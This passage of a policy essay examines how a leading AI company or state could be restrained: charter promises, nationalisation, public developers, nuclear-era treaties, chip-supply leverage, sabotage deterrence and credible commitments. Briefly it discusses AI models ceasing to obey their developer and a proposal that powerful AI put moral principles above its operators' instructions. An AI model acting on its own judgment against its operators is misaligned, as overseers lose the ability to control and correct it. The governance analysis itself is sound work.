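The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the best chance of enforcing the promise. Before they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, they required the new company to adopt the charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). But the campaign group points out that the promise isn't legally binding on the company because it isn't in the certificate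 of incorporation. The attorneys general could still argue that OpenAI had broken its agreement with them. They would then have to persuade a court that a particular competitor was safe enough and close enough to AGI, details that OpenAI left to "case-by-case agreements".

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors, could also insist on the promise. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model even when the company's own rules would allow it. But a year after the agreement, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to the critical website *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). One of the other two is Paul Christiano, whose doubts about decisive advantages came up earlier. The foundation also has a financial reason to prefer speed, because its right to extra shares depends on the share price rising fast enough.

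Even a perfectly enforceable version of the promise would do little to constrain a first mover, because it binds OpenAI only when somebody else is ahead. It could also make the leader stronger. If Larkfield has 100,000 chips and its closest competitor, with 50,000, joins it, Larkfield goes from having ten times as many chips as the third-largest developer to 15 times as many. This might be worthwhile if it gave Larkfield time to work on safety, but it would require a lot of trust in Larkfield. Joining forces might also break antitrust law. OpenAI's latest essay, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), says that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop competing.

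A more useful promise would bind whoever leads, as OpenAI's profit caps were meant to do. Such promises haven't lasted well:

- From 2019, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's commercial rights. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that this exclusion appeared to end on 27 April 2026.
- OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings and eventually removed all mention of safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says the new words serve the same goal.

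Different corporate structures don't seem to solve the problem. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google's ordinary corporation, OpenAI's changing structure, and Anthropic's combination of a public benefit corporation and a trust, and concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. One reason is that they constantly need money. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Unless an outsider can stop it, a company is therefore likely to renegotiate a promise that would cost its investors a lot.

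### Would public ownership be safer?

A government that can't regulate a leader might try to own it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left in the hands of oligarchs. Full nationalisation would give the government a legal right to the leader's models and chips, so it would no longer need a private owner's consent. But it wouldn't solve the problem of hidden information, because ministers would still know less than the engineers, some of whom might leave.

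The main objection to nationalisation is that it moves the concentrated power to whoever controls the government. A president with the best AI system might use it to watch opponents, win elections or replace officials who refuse orders. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman did not know about it until he became president. The government might resist a private leader, but if the leader were nationalised, courts and legislators would have to resist it and the executive together.

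Thierer (2026), in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, objects instead that officials would choose which companies and technologies to support, and progress would stagnate. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. That is reasonable for today's market, which has several competitors, but it does not help much if one company already has a decisive advantage.

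Thierer also rejects partial ownership, which has more political support. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that President Trump has explored government stakes too. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) says Sam Altman has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give the government a 5 per cent stake.

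A 5 per cent stake would give the government some of the profits but little control, and it could make regulatory capture worse. If Larkfield were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, and a safety rule that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the government $10 billion on paper. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that the companies may be looking for insurance against regulation.

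### A public competitor or a cooperative

A government could build its own alternative instead of buying the leader. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a public option, and are most interested in public cloud computing. A public cloud would limit what private companies could charge and give researchers computing power for work that companies don't want to fund. They warn against just renting machines from the dominant cloud companies and calling that a public option, because this would strengthen those companies.

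The main objection to a public AI developer is that it would probably be behind the leader. If it were three months behind, it could offer most customers a good alternative, but not if the leader were improving much faster. Even then, a public developer would be useful. Its engineers would know what training costs, which would narrow the range of costs that Larkfield could claim. The armed forces would also have another supplier, though with a weaker model. A public developer therefore seems a better investment than a small stake in the leader, if the government starts early enough.

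Cooperatives are owned by their users, so they have less reason to overcharge them, and they avoid both private shareholders and direct government control. Narechania and Sitaraman give examples such as the insurer State Farm and the dairy company Land O'Lakes. They suggest a research cloud owned by universities, nonprofits and the government, or an AI model whose users govern it. A cooperative would struggle to raise the tens of billions of dollars that frontier developers spend. It would also protect only its members, who might be happy to exploit everyone else if their cooperative gained a decisive advantage.

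### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom wants to spread ownership much more widely. In his *open global investment* model, private companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world can buy shares. Foreign rivals could invest too, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country, which might make them slightly less desperate to race. The model allows for one AGI company or several, and Bostrom doesn't say which is better. With only one, the government could waive antitrust law and hold back the company's competitors.

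Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American nationalised project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything, he puts world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92 and the nationalised project at 0.96. However, a few shareholders can control a company while owning little of it. In one of his illustrations, ordinary shares have one vote each and special shares have 1,000. If the founders held 1 per cent of the company's shares, all of them special, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says both profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed.

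The more serious objection is that Bostrom's model would make the leader harder to control. He wants the government to promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it. The company could also keep some data centres abroad, and politically powerful people would own shares and therefore oppose confiscation. These protections could help the company resist justified regulation too. If half of Congress owned Larkfield shares, a law that cut its profits would be hard to pass. Bostrom answers that the company and the government would each have a veto over the other, and that any realistic alternative also has serious flaws. He also intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence. But if the company became too powerful during that period, the government could no longer enforce its veto.

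### Dividing power more widely

Lawmakers could divide power among many institutions instead of choosing between the company and the government. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a version of the separation of powers for AI. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This is a claim about how AI systems affect society, and it does not depend on whether they are conscious or should have rights. The paper examines how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) move between the four actors. It recommends a federal system with many centres of authority, so that each actor can check the others.

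Treating AI as a separate actor could be misleading when there is a single leader. If Larkfield's models do what Larkfield wants, the company and its AI are one centre of power, and counting them separately might help the company avoid responsibility for what its models do. Treating them as separate becomes more useful if the models stop obeying the company, because a regulator that controlled only Larkfield's managers would no longer control its AI.

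The broader idea of dividing authority among many institutions is more promising. State attorneys general, courts, chip suppliers, independent cloud companies and a public developer could each restrain Larkfield even if the federal regulator failed. Larkfield would have to win over or defeat several of them, which is harder than capturing one commission. But a necessary rule could take longer to agree on, and Larkfield would have more places to delay it.

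## What could bind a state that pulls ahead?

A company would have to outgrow its government before it could safely ignore a regulator, but a leading state already has no public body above it that can cap its prices or order its break-up. International courts depend on the losing side to obey. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States, which had already withdrawn from the case, ignored the judgment and used its Security Council veto, which China also has, to block a resolution calling on it to comply.

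The tools of utility regulation can still exist between states, but each depends on the leading state's consent or on someone having leverage over that state.

| Tool | Version for a leading state | What it would rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Price or profit limits | A treaty that shares the gains from AI | The leader's continued consent |
| Mandated access | A promise to let other countries use the leader's models | Consent, unless other countries already hold copies |
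| Structural separation | An international body that owns the dangerous facilities | Consent, preferably before anyone leads |
| Line-of-business restriction | A ban on certain weapons or uses | Inspection, and rivals who can respond to cheating |
| Duty to serve | A promise not to cut off countries that depend on the leader | Something the leader needs from those countries |

Governments have tried versions of separation and mandated access before, with nuclear technology.

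### International ownership of the atom

In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson published a plan for giving them up. David Lilienthal chaired its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Acheson–Lilienthal report divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. An international authority would control the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that produced plutonium. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

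The advisers did not trust inspection alone. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. If no government may own such a plant, inspectors only have to find one to show a violation. Narechania and Sitaraman see the same advantage in separating a company's businesses. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that no government could gain a monopoly by seizing the ones on its soil.

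The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. It added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban the weapons and destroy existing ones before agreeing on controls, and it insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

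The dispute was largely about which side had to take the first risk. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs and expertise, while the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version, because he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

Going first would be an even bigger problem with AI. A leader could hand its data centres to an international body and secretly keep a copy of its best model, which is much easier to hide than a uranium plant. There would also be less time to negotiate. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, far longer than the 1946 talks, which failed after six months. A three-month lead in AI could end halfway through talks of that length.

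### Access in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is closer to mandated access. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept international inspections. In return, they kept the right to civil nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty. The treaty wasn't the only cause of this restraint, since American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons. It also has obvious gaps. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991,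 North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

The five nuclear states gave up much less under the Non-Proliferation Treaty than the other members did. They kept their weapons, with no deadline for disarming and no duty to accept the inspections required of the others. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000, but mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow, which each wanted the other to give something up, reached agreements. The treaty is therefore good evidence that leading states can restrain those behind them, but weak evidence that the reverse is possible.

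Some people who want the United States to lead in AI propose a similar bargain. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's version, in which the United States waits until it is clearly going to win and then offers China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept non-proliferation and safety rules. China would have to trust this promise from a country that, in Aschenbrenner's view, could probably destroy its nuclear forces.

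### Suppliers and allies

Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle threaten the United States if it pulled ahead, because American developers' chips depend on TSMC and ASML. So far, the United States has mostly used this supply chain to pressure others. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would force allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their export controls on China or face American restrictions on their chipmaking equipment, according to a Chinese state-media report, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). The bill would cover older ASML machines than the present controls do, and servicing as well as sales.

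The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the Dutch trade minister told parliament that his country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might lose all its business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). Ma adds that the minister is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and would consider countermeasures if it passed. The strongest countermeasure would be to withhold machines from the factories that supply American developers. But this would also hurt ASML, and the United States could retaliate because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for the company's most advanced machines.

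China has shown that a supplier can make the United States back down. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which many industries need. Within weeks the two countries agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

An embargo would be much weaker against a leader that was improving quickly, because it blocks new chips but leaves the leader with its existing ones. Suppose chips last five years, so a leader cut off from suppliers still has 80 per cent of its chips after a year. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given task every four months, the remaining chips could do 6.4 times as much as the full set could at the start. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since having fewer chips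 for experiments slows research. Still, suppliers have the most influence over a leader that expects to need several more generations of chips.

Allies can also refuse to host a leader's military bases or data centres, or stop sharing intelligence. These threats work only while the leader needs the help. A state with a decisive advantage might not need it, although it could still care what its allies thought. Allies would keep more influence if a large share of the leader's chips were already on their territory, where they could cut the chips' power supply.

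### Sabotage

A rival that can't persuade the leader might threaten to wreck its AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stand by while another turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think that, with the right precautions, this impulse to intervene could become a stable form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation that starts with cyberattacks and tampering with models, and ends with the destruction of data centres or the chip supply chain. Ideally, the threat alone would persuade governments to avoid provocative projects, so nobody would carry out these attacks.

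Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the leader finishes its project. Rivals therefore need to know how close the leader is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they probably could not. Satellites can find data centres, but a better training method may leave nothing for them to detect, and senior American officials said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Spies would have to watch a dozen or more laboratories in the United States alone. The leader would also find it hard to tell these spies from thieves, since information that shows how close it is might also help its rivals catch up.

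False alarms could be as dangerous as missed breakthroughs. AI Frontiers gives the example of China buying chips for a national cloud-computing service and the United States mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence. Suppose a spy agency makes 1,000 assessments of foreign projects, 20 of which involve real threats. If it detects 90 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other cases, it raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong almost three times out of four, but waiting for better evidence might leave it too late to act.

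A leader could make deterrence more stable by leaving itself vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first. In AI, governments could put data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill few civilians. But the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and a new arms race had become much less of a threat.

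Threats of sabotage are probably the strongest outside pressure on a leader that is still vulnerable. They would stop working once the leader gained a decisive advantage, because it could then protect its data centres or disarm its rivals. Rivals therefore have a reason to attack before then, which could start the war that the threats were meant to prevent.

### Courts and legislatures at home

A legislature might restrain a leading state from within, but only if it learns about an operation in time. Patell and Guest find large gaps in the American rules. Only Congress can declare war, but presidents often use limited force without its approval. They are supposed to report the use of force to Congress within 48 hours and end it within 60 days unless Congress agrees. In 2011 the government argued that its air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply.

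An AI-enabled attack could escape congressional oversight even if Congress tightened the rules. A 2014 bill would have required presidents to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Automated weapons might finish an attack in an afternoon without any soldiers taking part, so the bill might not have covered it. A covert cyberattack could get even less scrutiny, because in "extraordinary circumstances" a president can inform only eight congressional leaders and later extend the secrecy. Patell and Guest warn that Congress as a whole might never find out.

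Courts have been reluctant to fill these gaps. In 2000 an appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress over the bombing of Yugoslavia, ruling that they lacked standing.

A decisive advantage over other countries would also weaken domestic checks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the few people in charge of such a powerful AI system would have power over their own country too, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Katzke and Futerman therefore want powerful AI to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, though nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.

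### Could a leader prove that it will hold back?

A leading state might want to bind itself, if only to stop frightened rivals from attacking. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. The main difficulty they find is that a peaceful government and an aggressive one would both promise restraint before gaining the advantage, since neither wants a war before then.

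In their model, an aggressive government values domination at *V*. If it breaks a public promise, it pays a cost *m*, such as a damaged reputation. It keeps the promise only if

*m* ≥ *V*

For a country about to dominate the world, *V* could be enormous, and voters might not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an enemy. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help. A government that has already spent *m* ends up with *V* − *m* if it attacks and −*m* if it doesn't, so it still gains *V* by attacking. Intentions can also change, so a rival might trust the present American government but not the next one, or suspect that so much power would change anyone.

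Patell and Guest still think modest measures could be enough, because rivals would not be certain of the worst. In the model, a preventive war costs the rival *c*, and domination costs it *V_B*. If the rival thinks the chance of domination is *q*, it gains by attacking only if

*q* × *V_B* > *c*

Suppose war would be a tenth as bad for the rival as domination, so that it attacks if *q* is above 10 per cent. The rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get one, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. Multiplying these gives a *q* of 15 per cent, so the rival attacks. If the United States can reduce the last figure to 25 per cent, *q* falls to 7.5 per cent and the rival waits.

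Several measures could start soon:

- The government could appoint senior officials with a record of restraint and talk regularly to its rivals.
- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave.
- Congress could require consultation before a first strike, close the loopholes on covert action and demand fuller reports on secret AI weapons.

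Patell and Guest think each measure would probably be inadequate alone, but several together might reassure a rival. Some measures could backfire. For example, a new rule on AI weapons might lead a rival to think the United States was about to have such weapons.

They also describe stronger mechanisms, which they call speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Weapons could also contain locks that prevent a first strike, such as one that disables a missile when it crosses into a rival's airspace. Or a first strike could automatically shut down important American data centres.

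The nuclear agreement with Iran offers a partial precedent for an automatic penalty. Under a UN resolution of 2015, sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. This procedure avoided the veto that had divided the negotiators in 1946. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and the UN sanctions came back, although Russia and China rejected the move. But Iran was a weak state facing several stronger ones, so the example is weak evidence of how a penalty would work against a dominant power.

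Keeping chips abroad seems the most practical of these ideas, because outsiders wouldn't have to trust a lock they can't inspect. A leader could still attack its rival and the host country at the same time, or secretly build more data centres at home. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today. They think that if a rival were confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it, only a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs might make an American promise of restraint credible.

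### Should a democracy try to lead?

If little can bind a leader afterwards, it matters a great deal who leads. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, the case for it assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, that a country's safety depends on who that owner is, and that somebody else is already racing or soon will be. On this view, the United States should win because an authoritarian winner might abolish free elections everywhere and never lose power. Dario Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Supporters also argue that a slower race might not make AI much safer, because safety researchers need to study the most capable models.

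Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They conclude that a race would then be self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack first. A rival that didn't understand the danger might hold back, but then the United States would have no need to race it. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. A rival that thought it could win might also wait, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time for safety.

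Gaining a decisive advantage would require very fast progress, so even the winner could lose control of its AI. It could also lose its democracy to the few people in charge of the system. This threat to democracy most undermines the case for a democracy taking the lead, because that case relies on the elections, courts and legislatures that a decisive advantage would weaken.

The two sides also disagree about what kind of game the countries are playing. The numbers in the table come from the two papers, and only their order within each column matters.

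| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma (the case for racing) | Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman's view) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever the other does, but in the trust dilemma it should hold back if it expects the other to do the same. If we treat Katzke and Futerman's numbers as real values, it should hold back whenever it sees at least an 11 per cent chance that the other will. This supports their argument that inspections don't have to be perfect.

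The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments put survival first, so being at a rival's mercy should be among the worst outcomes, yet they score it only one point below a mutual race. If it scores −10 instead of 0, the country needs to be at least 58 per cent confident that the other is holding back before holding back itself. Katzke and Futerman give a similar example. If the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, a government that cares only about national survival will go ahead. Inspections would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10 per cent to change that decision.

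The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove a country isn't cheating may also expose its other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than most AI, because its data centres would be unusually large and separate from the civilian economy. That already looks doubtful, because the leading American developers also sell AI models, and often build their most capable models on the same chips as their commercial ones. Katzke and Futerman accept that better training methods or widely scattered data centres would make control harder.

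Their argument against racing is therefore stronger than their argument that a treaty is achievable. A government also has options between a treaty and an all-out race. It could try to avoid falling behind while keeping its chips exposed to allies, strengthening its legislature's powers and negotiating inspections.

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later they set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next meeting due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name is misleading because President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and China's statement calls it the AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes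 both governments as also agreeing to a communication channel for AI incidents. This channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither side would learn from it whether the other was about to pull ahead.
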